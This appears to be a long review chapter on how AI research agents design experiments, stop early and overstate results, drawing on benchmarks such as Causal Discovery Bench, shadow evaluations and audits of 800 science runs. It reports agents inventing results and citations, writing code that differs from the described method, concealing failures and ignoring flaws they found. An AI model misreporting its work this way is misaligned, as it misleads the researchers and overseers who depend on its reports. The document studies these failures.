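Ablations don't always settle why a method works. In *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?*, Gao, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined why diffusion models do well on repeated text. On six benchmarks, the autoregressive baseline averaged 46.8% and the diffusion model 48.1%. Masking some of the baseline's input raised its average to 48.0%, which closed nearly all of the gap. Dropout, an old technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised the baseline to 51.3%, well above the diffusion model.

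Other groups disagree. Ni and colleagues found that adding noise to the autoregressive model helps but can't close the gap. Prabhudesai and colleagues got no improvement from masking input or applying dropout to the attention layers, but nearly closed the gap by training on text in 16 different orders. Gao and colleagues also saw little benefit from dropout in the attention layers, and got their best result by applying it elsewhere in the network. The three studies used different models and amounts of data, so the cause is still unclear. Researchers who skipped these ablations would probably have credited the diffusion method as a whole and missed the disagreement.

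### What agents do with a budget for experiments

An ablation is a controlled comparison in which the researcher changes one thing and holds the rest fixed. *Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng et al., 2026) tests whether agents make such comparisons when each experiment costs money. The agent gets a simulated population, a set of variables and an outcome. It must identify every variable that directly affects the outcome and estimate the size of each effect. The variables have random names, so the agent can't guess from general knowledge, and the simulator holds the correct answer.

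The agent can pay to observe members of the population, or pay more for an experiment that sets chosen variables to different values in two random groups. It also chooses the sample size and decides when to submit. The main difficulty is telling indirect causes from direct ones. If A affects B and B affects the outcome, then changing A changes the outcome even though A isn't a direct cause. To discover that A is indirect, the agent has to hold B fixed while it changes A.

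The default budget was five times what a competent strategy was estimated to need. As a check, the researchers ran a simple statistical procedure that tests each candidate cause with a controlled experiment. It found the exact set of causes in 299 of 300 trials at the default budget, but in 60 of 300 at a fifth of that budget. The default budget was therefore large enough for an agent to gather the evidence it needed.

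The study covers 3,802 runs with 13 models, and the researchers fully scored 3,779 of them. For each wrong answer about a variable, a program checked what evidence the agent had collected. Of the errors the program attributed to a cause, 94.5% were conclusions the agent drew before it had enough evidence. Usually the agent had never tested the variable, had not held the others fixed, or had used too small a sample.

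The scoring rules inflate this figure somewhat. The program counted only experiments, so it treated a variable as untested even if the agent had analysed it properly from observations. It also attributed each error to the earliest missing step, so an agent that never collected the evidence couldn't be counted as misreading it. But a separate test supports the same conclusion. When the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from controlled experiments, it identified the right causes in 14 of 15 tasks. With the same amount of data from uncontrolled experiments, it did so in 9.

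The researchers then gave an agent up to 125 times the budget, without analysis tools.

| | Smallest budget | 125 times as much |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with exactly the right causes | 17% | 78% |
| Runs with any controlled experiment | 0% | 15% |
| Errors on variables never tested | 90% | 0% |
| Errors on variables tested without control | 6% | 81% |

More money clearly helped, but the agent spent it on testing more variables, still mostly without holding the others fixed. (The breakdown of errors at the largest budget is based on only 16 errors.) Even with the extra money, the agent was right less often than the simple procedure had been at the default budget. A larger budget can make up for poor experimental design, but this is very expensive.

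Two changes improved the design itself at no cost. When the researchers capped how much data the agent could buy at once, the share of runs with a controlled experiment rose from 22% to 73%, and the share with exact answers rose from 21% to 64%. The best cap was close to the sample size each test needed, so the agent in effect no longer had to choose it. With a written five-step procedure, three models that had never run controlled experiments unprompted did so, and found the exact causes in 87%, 73% and 40% of tasks. GPT-6 Astra ran such experiments without being told to and reached 100%, so not all current models have this failure.

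Some agents were right without having the evidence, so a correct answer doesn't show that the agent did the work. In a comparison of six models, the two weakest settled only 2% and 5% of the candidate relationships, but named exactly the right causes in 13% and 33% of tasks. The benchmark shows that agents often conclude too early even when they could continue, but it can't measure unreported reductions because it has no experimental plan or written paper. Its simulated causes are also much simpler than a machine learning project.

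### When a small experiment is enough

Researchers need small experiments because they can't test every idea at full scale. *DataDecide* (2025) measured how well small experiments work for choosing a language model's training data by training models of different sizes on 25 collections of text. The ranking at 150 million parameters correctly predicted the better of two collections at a billion parameters in about 80% of comparisons. That is useful for deciding what to try next, but a paper that reported each of these predictions as a finding would be wrong about one time in five.

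Better design can make small runs more reliable. Wang and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate in small runs made them much better at predicting which of 23 data recipes would work at full scale. Researchers can also run both methods with the same seeds and compare the results pair by pair, which removes the variation they share. *When +1% Is Not Enough* (2025) proposes a statistical procedure for gains of about 1% that uses only about three such pairs.

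Sometimes a single seed is the efficient choice. An agent can often turn one idea into several different programs, and results vary between programs as well as between seeds. In *The Implementation Lottery*, Ning, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied this on 31 classification tasks. They estimate that writing more programs and running each with one seed is best, unless writing a program takes around 10 to 13 times as many resources as running it. This is still replication, since the agent tests the idea several times.

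Researchers can also use a pilot to decide how large the main experiment should be. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends running about ten seeds, measuring the variation and calculating how many more the study needs. In the image classifier example, running both methods on ten seeds each would take 40 GPU-hours, so an agent with only 10 GPU-hours would need a way to screen ideas with less compute. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) searches with single-seed runs, but its scaffold first measures how much a fixed baseline varies between seeds. The scaffold then reruns the top few candidates on fresh seeds and accepts an improvement only if it clearly exceeds that variation.

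If the agent in the example spends its 10 GPU-hours training each method twice at full length, it has a 16% chance of ranking the methods wrongly. Running five seeds for five epochs each would measure performance after short training more precisely, but the ranking might change by the twentieth epoch. Readers can allow for either risk if the agent discloses the cut and narrows its claim. A reader who knows the agent ran two seeds can work out the 16% risk, while one who believes it ran the planned five would estimate 6%.

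## Why do agents stop while time and money remain?

A tight budget explains many of the small experiments described so far, but agents also stop with plenty of time and money left. Judging from the logs, the two most common reasons appear to be that the agent wrongly believes it has finished and that it has done about as much work as its model usually does before stopping.

### Two unpublished research questions

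Kirgis and colleagues provide the fullest record of how research agents use a generous budget. They gave agents the central question of a paper that was not yet public, and asked the paper's authors to grade the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. In this design, which they call a shadow evaluation, the agent can't have memorised the answer and can't look it up online. The graders know the question very well because they have worked on it for months.

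The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a major machine learning conference. The first was about language models' personas, the stable character a model shows in its answers. The agent had to find out whether a persona breaks down into separate traits that researchers can control by changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. The second was about TabPFN and similar models, which make predictions from tables of data such as clinical records. These models get worse without warning when new data differ from the examples they started with. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when accuracy drops but not when the change in the data is harmless.

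Both agents used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in a scaffold called OpenClaw. Each had $3,000 of model credit, further credit for GPUs, its own virtual machine and full access to the web. The researchers set a deadline of five days and later extended it to six. The papers' authors had helped set these budgets to allow a substantial answer. The agents could check the clock and their spending at any time and hand parts of the work to subagents (further instances of the model).

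The agents did all the engineering without help. They fixed crashing GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced two complete papers, but the original authors clearly rejected both.

| Criterion | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2, reject | 1, strong reject |

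The graders objected to the agents' choices and reasoning more than to the number of experiments. Viet Nguyen, who graded the TabPFN paper, wrote that the agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded too quickly that no such signal could work. David Africa, who graded the Personas paper, called its methods "bizarre" and complained that the agent had picked the five main traits by hand.

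Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Some of the researchers are known for doubting that AI research will soon accelerate on its own, which they disclose as a possible bias. These concerns affect the grades more than the record of when the agents stopped, because that record comes from the logs.

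### Five hours of exploration

In pilot runs, agents settled on an approach too quickly, so the researchers told later agents to spend a minimum amount of time exploring. For the first 48 hours, an agent could not start writing its paper unless a subagent judged that it had explored enough, but this rule did not solve the problem.

The Personas agent planned to compare three methods and set aside 42 hours for exploration. It tested the first method, saw some basic positive results and stopped exploring after 5 hours, without pursuing the other two. The TabPFN agent considered six approaches and rejected all of them within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never fundamentally changed direction again. Instead, it argued that the kind of alarm it was looking for could not exist and wrote a paper about the negative result. The task may have encouraged this, because it required a paper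 and gave the agent no way to report that it had nothing worth publishing.

Each agent could send its finished PDF to a reviewer subagent that saw only the PDF and a review form. The reviewer never recommended acceptance. The TabPFN agent went through ten rounds of review and revision and got a "weak reject" every time. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, which made the papers more accurate but left the main weaknesses in place. One agent declared its project complete seven hours before the deadline, shortly after its reviewer rejected the paper again.

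The agents may not have known that their work was inadequate when they stopped. Both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewer would ever have accepted a good one. If a reviewer rejects every draft whatever the author changes, further revision starts to look pointless. Even so, the rejections gave the agents a reason to try a different approach, and they had enough time to do so.

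At the end, the Personas agent had spent just over a third of its $3,000 and the TabPFN agent about 40%. Those figures understate how much the agents worked. The TabPFN agent submitted its final draft with only two of its 144 hours left. At the rate it was spending, its credit would have lasted about two weeks. To spend more in the time it had, it would have had to run more work in parallel, for instance by giving several subagents a different approach each. In both runs, the more important early stop came days before the end, when the agent gave up looking for a better approach.

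Kirgis and colleagues think the agents have a poor sense of how much they can do in an hour. Language models learn from text by and about people, for whom a few hours is a short time, whereas an agent can revise a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers didn't test it.

The agents may also have lost track of their instructions. They acknowledged the exploration rules at first but later ignored them, perhaps because the scaffold kept compressing their working memory. A bug in OpenClaw made this worse by forcing 14 restarts in the TabPFN run and five in the Personas run, and the agent lost some of its context each time. The researchers doubt that the bug changed the outcome, since the two runs failed in the same ways despite different numbers of restarts.

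### Ten hours of training with 21 hours left

Agents also give up on individual experiments too early. *InnovatorBench* (Wu, Fu et al., 2025) tested agents on 20 research tasks about language models, many of which involved long training runs. One agent had started a training run that would take about 10 hours, and it had about 21 hours left. It noted that training was very slow, that its time was limited and that it could submit only three attempts for scoring. It then killed the job to look for a simpler approach that would train faster.

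The agent could have let the job finish and still had 11 hours for something else. Wu and colleagues call this impatience and say it led to a worse result. Ending a training run early can be sensible if the method looks wrong, but the agent said it objected to the speed. Unlike the agents in the neuroscience study described earlier, which ended their training because they had misread the clock, this agent knew roughly how much time it had and still acted as if it had too little.

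Waiting is harder for an agent than for a person, who can start a job and go home. The scaffold prompts the agent for another action after each result, so the agent has to choose to do nothing. Wu and colleagues gave their agents a "sleep" command to let them wait. Claude Sonnet 4 paused properly during training, but GPT-5 fell into a rapid loop of actions once training began, which ended its runs early. Both models date from 2025, and the GPT-5 example is a single illustrative case, so we can't infer from it how often agents kill jobs that they have time to finish.

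An agent can also keep working while giving up on the part that matters. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to recover the hidden parameters of physical equations in six problems. Its score was its average improvement over a reference solution. After four attempts, the agent beat the reference on four problems but was so far behind on one, about fluid flow through porous material, that its average was −2.03.

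The agent correctly noted in its log that the porous-flow problem, where it scored −12.1, was the main obstacle. It made one more attempt, decided that the data were too limited, and spent the rest of its budget on a problem where it was already ahead. That raised its score on the easier problem from 0.38 to 0.79, but the average rose only to −1.96. Halving the deficit on the porous-flow problem would have raised the average by about 1 point, roughly fourteen times the gain it got. The agent may have been right that the data limited its score there, but one failed attempt was weak evidence for that.

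### Runs that end by accident

Some agents stop early because they ask for input that no one is there to give. In *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for agents that research practical questions on the web, GPT-5.6 Sol and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro sometimes asked a follow-up question instead of starting work. This is often the right thing to do in an ordinary chat, but the scaffold had no user to reply, so the question could end the run before the agent had written a report.

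Other agents stop because they misunderstand the size of the task. *Agent in a Bottle* (Sonthalia, Puerto et al., 2026) gave agents millions of items to process and a budget of 10 hours and 5 million tokens. Asking a language model about every item would far exceed that budget, so each agent had to build something more efficient, such as a small specialised model.

In one run, Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite opened a file of 2.6 million product searches. The file viewer displayed the first 49 lines and a warning that there were more. The agent concluded that the file had 49 entries, answered those and marked the task complete with nearly 4.95 million tokens left. Because it had mistaken the excerpt for the whole file, telling it to use more of its budget might not have helped unless it also looked at the file again.

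Across ten models and three tasks, agents ended 39 of the 60 runs themselves. The other 21 ran until they hit the token limit, and eight of those, including four by GPT-5.6 Sol, had not delivered the required file of answers. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol reminded itself to watch the budget, then started a script that labelled thousands of items one by one, and the budget ran out soon afterwards. Agents in the benchmark had tools to check their remaining budget, but some still stopped far too soon and others used it all up before they had anything to hand in.

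Premature stops are hard to count because someone has to judge whether the agent should have continued. Fei and colleagues group stopping early with two related faults, polishing one small part of a solution and sticking with a failed approach. Together, the three make up about 3% of all recorded faults, or about 390 instances in 800 runs. Each fault is counted at most once per run, so the agent stopped early in at most about half the runs, and probably in far fewer. The researchers also consider this group of labels less certain than most of the others.

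### How much work an agent does before it stops

Running out of time seems to explain few of the failures in *Multi-step SWE* (2026), which tested agents on software tasks where they keep building on their own earlier code. Only 12% of the failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit, and agents gave the time budget as a reason for stopping in 3%. In 52% of the failed steps, the agent reported that the step was complete and mentioned no problem.

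Successful and failed attempts also took about the same time. When a model sometimes passed and sometimes failed the same step, the median ratio between the two durations was 1.05. Agents typically stopped once the public tests or their own tests passed, whether or not the code was right. In one case, an agent using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash saw its program return "not a number" where the documentation required a zero. The agent accepted this because the previous version of the code did the same, and stopped with more than three hours left.

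Huang and Xiao (2026), in *Compiled Agency*, analysed stopping in more detail, using 1,110 sessions across 19 games, from a small dungeon-crawler to the strategy games StarCraft II and Civilization. The agent's task was to write a program that plays a game by itself. The agent started with a description of the game, a way to interact with it and an empty file. It designed its own tests and decided when it was done. The researchers then replayed saved versions of the program on game setups the agent had never seen, to compare the agent's decisions with the program's real performance.

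The agents were not told of any budget or deadline, so the natural time to stop was when the program worked. Unannounced time limits did end some sessions, but the main analysis of stopping excludes them. Huang and Xiao call a session "saturated" once the agent has seen results that show the task is solved. For the dungeon-crawler, this meant winning at least 95% of the games in one of the agent's own tests, and for StarCraft II, winning consecutive full games.

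In 91% of the dungeon-crawler sessions, the agent never reached that point. How much work it did before the session ended depended mainly on the model. The researchers measured work by transcript consumed, which is roughly the amount of new text the model took in during the session. The median ranged from 102,000 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5 to about 1.3 million for GPT-5.6 Sol. For six of the seven models tested on several games, the median stayed within a factor of 1.15 from one game to another.

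Huang and Xiao describe stopping as a race between two events:

stopping point = min(S + w, B)

The agent stops at S + w or B, whichever comes first. S is the point at which it first sees the task solved, w is a period of further polishing, and B is the model's typical transcript length. The agent stops because it has evidence of success if S + w comes first, but without that evidence if B does. This rule predicted new sessions better than B alone for seven of the ten models.

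B describes a pattern in the data, and nobody has found a mechanism in the models that produces it. Most sessions ended well before the scaffold had to compress anything, which counts against the obvious explanation that the model runs out of working memory. The pattern holds for medians rather than single sessions, which varied by a factor of two or three even with the same model and game. GPT-5.6 Sol's Civilization sessions did not fit it at all, and some ran to sixteen times the model's typical amount. The researchers devised the race rule after seeing the data, although a separate preregistered analysis agreed with it.

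The last test in a session often didn't help the agent decide whether to stop. With seven of the nine models other than GPT-6 Astra, the agent usually finished by testing a program it hadn't changed, mostly on game setups it had already used. In the dungeon-crawler, the same program gets the same result every time it plays the same setup, so repeating a test adds no information. Of the 91 dungeon-crawler sessions that agents ended themselves, 65 finished with a test that included no new setups.

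GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, never stopped after a failed test. After every failure it changed the program and tested again, and in all 14 sessions that it ended itself, it stopped only after its tests showed the task solved. Its final tests still mostly reused old setups, and twice it edited the program after its last large test and then checked the edit on a single setup. It is also unclear how Astra behaves when it is stuck, because it solved these games too quickly for the researchers to estimate a typical amount of work for it. It might have one that only harder tasks would reveal.

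The game results fit the shadow evaluations in one respect. An agent working on an open research question may never see clear evidence that it has succeeded, so S might never arrive and only B could end the run. That would explain why the Opus agents finished with papers their own reviewer had rejected. But Huang and Xiao studied only games, often with six or fewer sessions per combination of model and game, and the shadow evaluations had a stated deadline. Nobody has checked whether the same pattern holds for machine learning research.

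### Does it help to make an agent continue?

Simple changes to the scaffold can prevent early stops. *PaperBench* added a second scaffold, IterativeAgent, because most models submitted their work early under its basic one. Each call to the model in IterativeAgent prompts it only for the next step towards reproducing the assigned paper, which made early finishes much less likely. IterativeAgent also has no submission tool and automatically sends another message if the model replies without taking an action, so the agent has to keep working until time runs out.

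A person can also keep an agent working. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the leaderboard of PostTrainBench, a benchmark in which agents improve small language models within a fixed time, has a note saying that someone had to prompt GPT-5.5 by hand to continue whenever it stopped early. The published score therefore reflects GPT-5.5's performance with this prompting, and a user who leaves it alone may get a worse result.

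Using the whole budget doesn't guarantee a better result. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the TabPFN experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. This time, whenever the agent stopped with time and money left, another instance of the model reviewed the paper, and the agent had to resume work after receiving the review.

This was the run mentioned earlier, in which the agent used up its $3,000 with nearly 100 hours left. It spent most of the money testing different hypotheses before it began to scale up a candidate solution. The few hundred dollars left for writing paid for only a couple of rounds of revision. The experiments were again too small, the paper made no new contribution, and the draft had badly formatted figures and no appendices. The agent did find and use a real dataset in which the data had shifted, an improvement on the Opus agent, which had relied almost entirely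 on artificial shifts. The model, the scaffold and the restart rule all changed at once, so we can't say which of them caused the difference.

The extra day that the researchers gave the two Opus agents also tested whether more time helps. The Personas agent used it to test a new method for nine hours on three GPUs, and the method failed decisively. The TabPFN agent submitted another draft and got another weak reject. Kirgis and colleagues tentatively conclude that more time would have produced longer papers with the same flaws. They think more reasoning at each step is more promising. In the pilot runs without its extended reasoning mode, Opus 4.8 finished within a few days and produced much worse papers.

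Sonthalia and colleagues repeated the 21 runs that had hit the token limit, telling the agents the same budget but letting them exceed it. The table gives the largest reported changes and one disappointing case. Each score averages two runs, and the last column compares the new score with the same model's score when it answered a sample of items one at a time.

| Model and task | With cutoff | Without cutoff | Share of one-at-a-time score |
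|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, detecting AI-written text | 0.713 | 0.929 | Over 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, detecting AI-written text | 0.500 | 0.800 | About 86% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extracting product details | 0.184 | 0.386 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, matching products to searches | 0.198 | 0.272 | About 49% |

These are large gains, but part of the improvement probably came from submitting any answer at all. An agent that guesses or submits nothing scores 0.500 on detecting AI-written text, and several of the original runs had ended without an answer file. The reruns also started from scratch, so some of the difference could be luck. Across all 60 runs, the number that scored clearly below the one-at-a-time score fell only from 48 to 47.

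The experiment also leaves out the agents that stopped by choice. Many of their poor results came from bad decisions that more tokens wouldn't necessarily fix. In two runs, for example, Claude Sonnet 5 gave the whole job of extracting product details to a small general-purpose model without training it for the task. One run used 4.68 million tokens and the other 1 million, and both scored less than half of what Sonnet 5 scored by answering directly.

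The game sessions suggest that extra time keeps producing real gains only on tasks at the limit of a model's ability. In the dungeon-crawler, the current models in the study reached 90% of their final performance within the first 25–40% of a session. After that, new versions of the program mostly won back games that earlier versions had won and later ones had lost. Even on tasks at the limit of a model's ability, long sessions could fail completely. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent worked on Civilization for about 190 hours, until the researchers stopped it, and its program won none of its 16 games. Two other sessions with the same model and settings produced programs that won 12 and 16.

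New evidence can matter more than extra time. Huang and Xiao paused dungeon-crawler sessions partway through and resumed each one as two copies. One copy kept testing its program on the same game setups as before, and the other got new ones. Neither copy could tell which group it was in, and both could work as long as they liked up to the same limit. With Claude Fable 5, nine of the twelve pairs finished, and the copy with new setups produced the better program in all nine. Its win rate in the final games was 12.4 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1).

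The benefit didn't appear with two other models. Most of the Opus 5 programs were already almost perfect when the researchers paused the sessions, so they had little room to improve. Some Sonnet 5 agents never used the available tests. An agent told to continue may need both a reason to doubt its result and the ability to act on that doubt, and a larger budget doesn't provide either of these.

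## How often do agents report success that their own runs do not support?

Auditors who compare agents' reports with the files from their runs often find that the reports claim more than the runs showed. Published rates of overclaiming range from 5% to 78%, depending on the agent, the kind of claim and how the auditors counted.

### Eight hundred runs in seven sciences

Fei and colleagues provide the largest set of counts. They started with 5,878 published papers, dropped those that depended on laboratory work or unavailable data, and turned 100 of the rest into research tasks. Each task describes what scientists knew before the paper and what still puzzled them, but leaves out the paper's method and findings. The tasks span seven sciences, with topics including battery wear, gravitational waves and small businesses' use of digital technology.

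Each of eight systems attempted every task once. Six used Claude Code as the scaffold, with Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.7-Max, GLM-5.2, MiniMax-M3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the model. The other two were GPT-5 mini in Codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash in Gemini CLI.

Human experts read complete runs, noted every fault they saw and grouped the faults into 45 patterns. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 then audited all 800 runs, including their code, logs and data, and matched the faults it found to these patterns. Counting each pattern at most once per run, it recorded 12,712 faults, or about 16 per run. The table lists the patterns most directly related to claims of success.

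| What the agent does | Share of the 800 runs |
|---|---|
| Finds a serious flaw in its self-review but doesn't fix it | 82.5% |
| Exaggerates its findings and conceals negative results or failed attempts | 78.1% |
| Draws a conclusion that its experiments don't support | 77.5% |
| Writes code that differs from the method it describes | 72.1% |
| Makes claims that no run supports | 60.5% |
| Invents citations or experimental steps while writing the report | 39.0% |
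| Invents results | 15.6% |

### From exaggeration to invention

For one of the exaggerated reports, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro compared two object-detection programs. They scored 0.015 and 0.150 on a scale where 1 is perfect and a usable detector needs well over 0.5. The agent's headline was a "9.8× improvement". It admitted that both scores were low but argued that the relative gain was the reliable finding. The label for this pattern refers to concealed negative results, but this agent disclosed them and drew the wrong conclusion.

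Other reports describe work that the agent didn't do. An agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash claimed that its model of gravitational waves included a second-order correction from published physics calculations, but the code used a simple formula that the agent had written. The agent then concluded that the correction was "strictly mandatory" for LISA, a planned gravitational-wave observatory in space, although the size of the effect depended on the numbers in its own formula.

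A claim can also contradict the run's own results file. An agent using GPT-5 mini reported that removing half the connections in a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules. The results file gave 1,191.4 picojoules for both the original and the reduced network. The agent had apparently halved the number while writing, assuming that the hardware would skip the removed connections.

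In all of these cases, an auditor could compare the agent's claim with something it had run, which isn't possible when an agent invents a result. An agent using MiniMax-M3 was pooling the results of earlier studies, but one study's numbers were in images that the web tool couldn't read. The tool replied that it could not "fabricate or estimate these numbers". The agent filled in assumed averages anyway and reported pooled effects with confidence intervals. Even this is a borderline case of invention, because some of the other data were real and the agent described the step as a reconstruction.

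The frequency of invented results varied widely between models. The judge found them in 3 of 100 runs each for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, but in 36 for Qwen3.7-Max. The total number of faults varied much less, from about 14 per run with Opus 4.8 to 18 with Qwen3.7-Max. Better models may therefore stop making up numbers but still overstate what they found.

Invented citations and experimental steps were more common than invented results. In a study of historical texts about heredity, an agent using DeepSeek-V4-Pro described a robustness check based on a catalogue of 30 passages from one book and 14 from another, but its code contained no such catalogue. An automated grader compared the run's conclusion with the original paper's and gave the run full marks.

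### A flaw the agent found and left in place

Most commonly, the agent notices a flaw but doesn't fix it. A run about heating and cooling in buildings shows this most clearly. The agent had to test whether a small, easily understood model could forecast energy demand better than a neural network. It downloaded real data and split them by date, so that the models would be trained on earlier data and tested on later data. It then trained an LSTM, a kind of neural network for sequences, and two generalised additive models (GAMs), which add up a separate effect for each input.

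The smaller GAM had 22.4% less error than the LSTM. The arithmetic was correct, but the LSTM had barely learned anything. Its R², the share of variation a model explains, was 0.076, where 0 is no better than always predicting the average. The agent itself noted that scores above 0.6 are typical for this task. If the 22.4% refers to root-mean-square error, the GAM's R² would be only about 0.44, which is also below the typical range.

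In its report's self-review, the agent wrote that the baseline was "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "therefore uninterpretable". It could have retrained the LSTM or added the simplest possible baseline, which predicts that the next value will equal the last one. Fei and colleagues estimate that adding this baseline would have taken one line of code. The agent did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% improvement.

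The agent's full report shows that the comparison is worthless, but someone who reads only the abstract will believe it. By the definitions used here, this is an unsupported success claim but not an unreported reduction, because the agent disclosed the flaw.

An agent using Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake when estimating how strongly a process favours one of two mirror-image forms of a molecule. It reported a "robust" energy difference of about 2 units, against exactly zero in a control experiment. In its self-review, the agent noted that the control had to come out at zero because the program had used identical sets of positions for both forms. It also noted that individual energies scattered by about 9 units and that one seed had given the opposite answer. It left all of this out of its conclusion and still called the result robust.

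### Quotas for finding faults

The judge's method probably raised these rates, which at face value suggest that almost every research run ends with a flawed or inflated claim. The judge was instructed to find 25 to 40 distinct problems per run, and a checking program normally rejected any analysis with fewer than 28, though some kinds of run had lower limits. After a rejection, the judge had to list at least five more problems than before.

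The checking program also required at least three problems with the writing of each report and three with the agent's self-review, even if the report was nearly flawless. The judge had only four patterns for labelling writing problems and six for self-review problems, two of which almost never occurred. The high rates for these patterns are therefore partly a product of the design, though the judge could weaken this effect by leaving a problem unlabelled.

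But the quotas can't explain everything. The judge had to support every problem with evidence, such as a line in a log or an exact number. It also used some labels sparingly, such as invented results (15.6%). Human experts mostly agreed with its labels on a sample of 50 runs, though they used the same rubric.

The 82.5% figure also partly penalises honesty, because the judge's rules gave no credit for naming a flaw unless the agent acted on it. An agent that ran out of time and openly described an unfixed flaw could get the same label as one that hid it. An agent that never noticed the flaw couldn't get this label, although it could get others for a poor review.

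One mistake can also account for several of the sixteen patterns per run. The broken LSTM alone could count as a weak baseline, counterevidence left out of the conclusion, an exaggerated headline and an uncorrected flaw. Adding the rates together would therefore count the same mistake several times.

Each system attempted each task only once, so the study doesn't measure how much results vary from run to run. If the 800 runs were independent, the margin of error on the 60.5% figure would be about 3 points. But all eight systems shared the same 100 tasks, and if the outcome depended entirely on the task, the margin would be nearly 10 points. The gap in invented results is too large to be sampling error, with 95% confidence intervals of roughly 1% to 9% for Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5 and 27% to 46% for Qwen3.7-Max.

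The rates may also be a poor guide to machine learning research. In many of the other sciences, the agent can't collect new data, so it builds a simulation and draws conclusions from that. In one run, an agent simulated 400 farmers dealing with either private companies or cooperatives. It assigned the cooperatives more reliable payments and more stable contracts, and the cooperatives came out ahead. The judge found some form of circular test or shortcut in 69% of all runs. In machine learning, an agent can usually train the actual model it wants to study, so it has less need to rely on a simulation.

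In a few runs, the agent never produced a paper in which it could overclaim. One run ended after about 65 seconds, when the agent had only written down a hypothesis. These runs still count in the denominator, so the rates of overclaiming among finished papers are probably a little higher than the published rates.

### Four attempts at a paper

Trehan and Chopra followed four projects closely enough to see where false claims of success came from, though they didn't measure any rates. The projects were the planning and card-game projects described earlier, a second project on world models, and a study of jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Only the jailbreak study became a finished paper.

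The agents declared success despite obvious failures when they evaluated results, revised their plans and outlined papers. In an early example from the planning project's log, the coding agent replaced the planned method with a simpler one and announced that the new version would be "aligned with cutting edge ML research in World Models" before that version had produced any results.

The agents were no more critical when they had results to look at. In one case, they still tested their hypothesis against a baseline that performed 95% below published benchmarks. Agents had recognised the same fault in the broken LSTM, but they missed it here. In the jailbreak study, no agent flagged the degenerate (essentially meaningless) output until a person stepped in.

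The claims grew again during writing, when Claude Code would call the work "the first ever paper" in its area or credit it with "seminal contributions" regardless of the results. People and Claude Code therefore edited the jailbreak paper together in two rounds, the second specifically to tone down overoptimistic claims.

Agents4Science 2025, a conference for papers with AI systems as first authors, accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions, including the edited paper. The paper reported that a plausible way of detecting jailbreaks doesn't work reliably. Its acceptance shows that the agents could contribute to a sound paper, but not that they would have reported the result accurately without editing.

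Four projects are too few to show how common these failures are. Trehan and Chopra identified them by observation, and people stopped most of the failed experiments before the agents could write them up. The models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, date from 2025.

### 117 papers, with and without the files

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, tested how much a reviewer misses by reading only the paper. They had three coding agents each write three papers on each of 13 computer science topics, 117 papers in total. The agents were Claude Code running Opus 4.6, Codex running GPT-5.4, and Kimi Code running K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

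The written guidelines told agents to estimate the cost of the plan in advance and simplify it if it was too expensive. Agents then had to carry out every step or leave a file explaining why they had skipped one, so an agent that quietly dropped an experiment was breaking an explicit rule. Every number in the paper also had to match the results files.

The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an existing automated tool, scored each paper from 0 to 10 based on the manuscript alone. The three coding agents then reviewed each paper with access to its code, logs and results. Finally, two of the researchers inspected each paper and its files by hand.

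| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review score, manuscript only | 5.45 | 4.93 | 4.24 |
| Review score, with files | 4.60 | 4.51 | 3.38 |
| Papers that don't match their files | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Papers with false references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Papers with too few experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Papers that depart from the plan | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
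| Hours spent per paper | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Judging the manuscripts alone, the Stanford tool rated Claude Code's papers almost as highly as those of human researchers. Claude Code's score of 5.45 falls between the tool's averages for 100 papers that ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, had accepted (5.59) and 100 that it had rejected (5.34). But the tool barely distinguishes good papers from bad ones. It scored the accepted and rejected papers only 0.25 points apart, while human reviewers had scored them 1.52 points apart.

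Scores fell for all three agents once reviewers could see the files. The files may not explain the whole drop, because the reviewers also changed and some were much stricter than others. Across the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89 and Kimi Code 5.69. If Kimi Code had been the only reviewer, every agent's average would have gone up. To isolate the effect of the files, the same reviewer would have to score each paper with and without them.

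The change in the gap between agents is more informative. Claude Code led Codex by 0.52 points when reviewers had only the manuscripts, but by only 0.09 when they also had the files. Uniformly stricter reviewers would have lowered both scores equally. Codex's papers usually matched their files, and its score fell only about half as much as those of the other two agents, as we would expect if reviewers were reacting to what they found in the files.

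The manual inspection gives the clearest evidence because it doesn't depend on review scores. The researchers found mismatches in 44 of the 117 papers, including wrong numbers, settings that differ from the code, and components that the agent described but never built. Zhang and colleagues call all of these "fabricated results", but a wrong setting could be an honest mistake. Their category for false references also includes both incorrect publication details and papers that don't exist.

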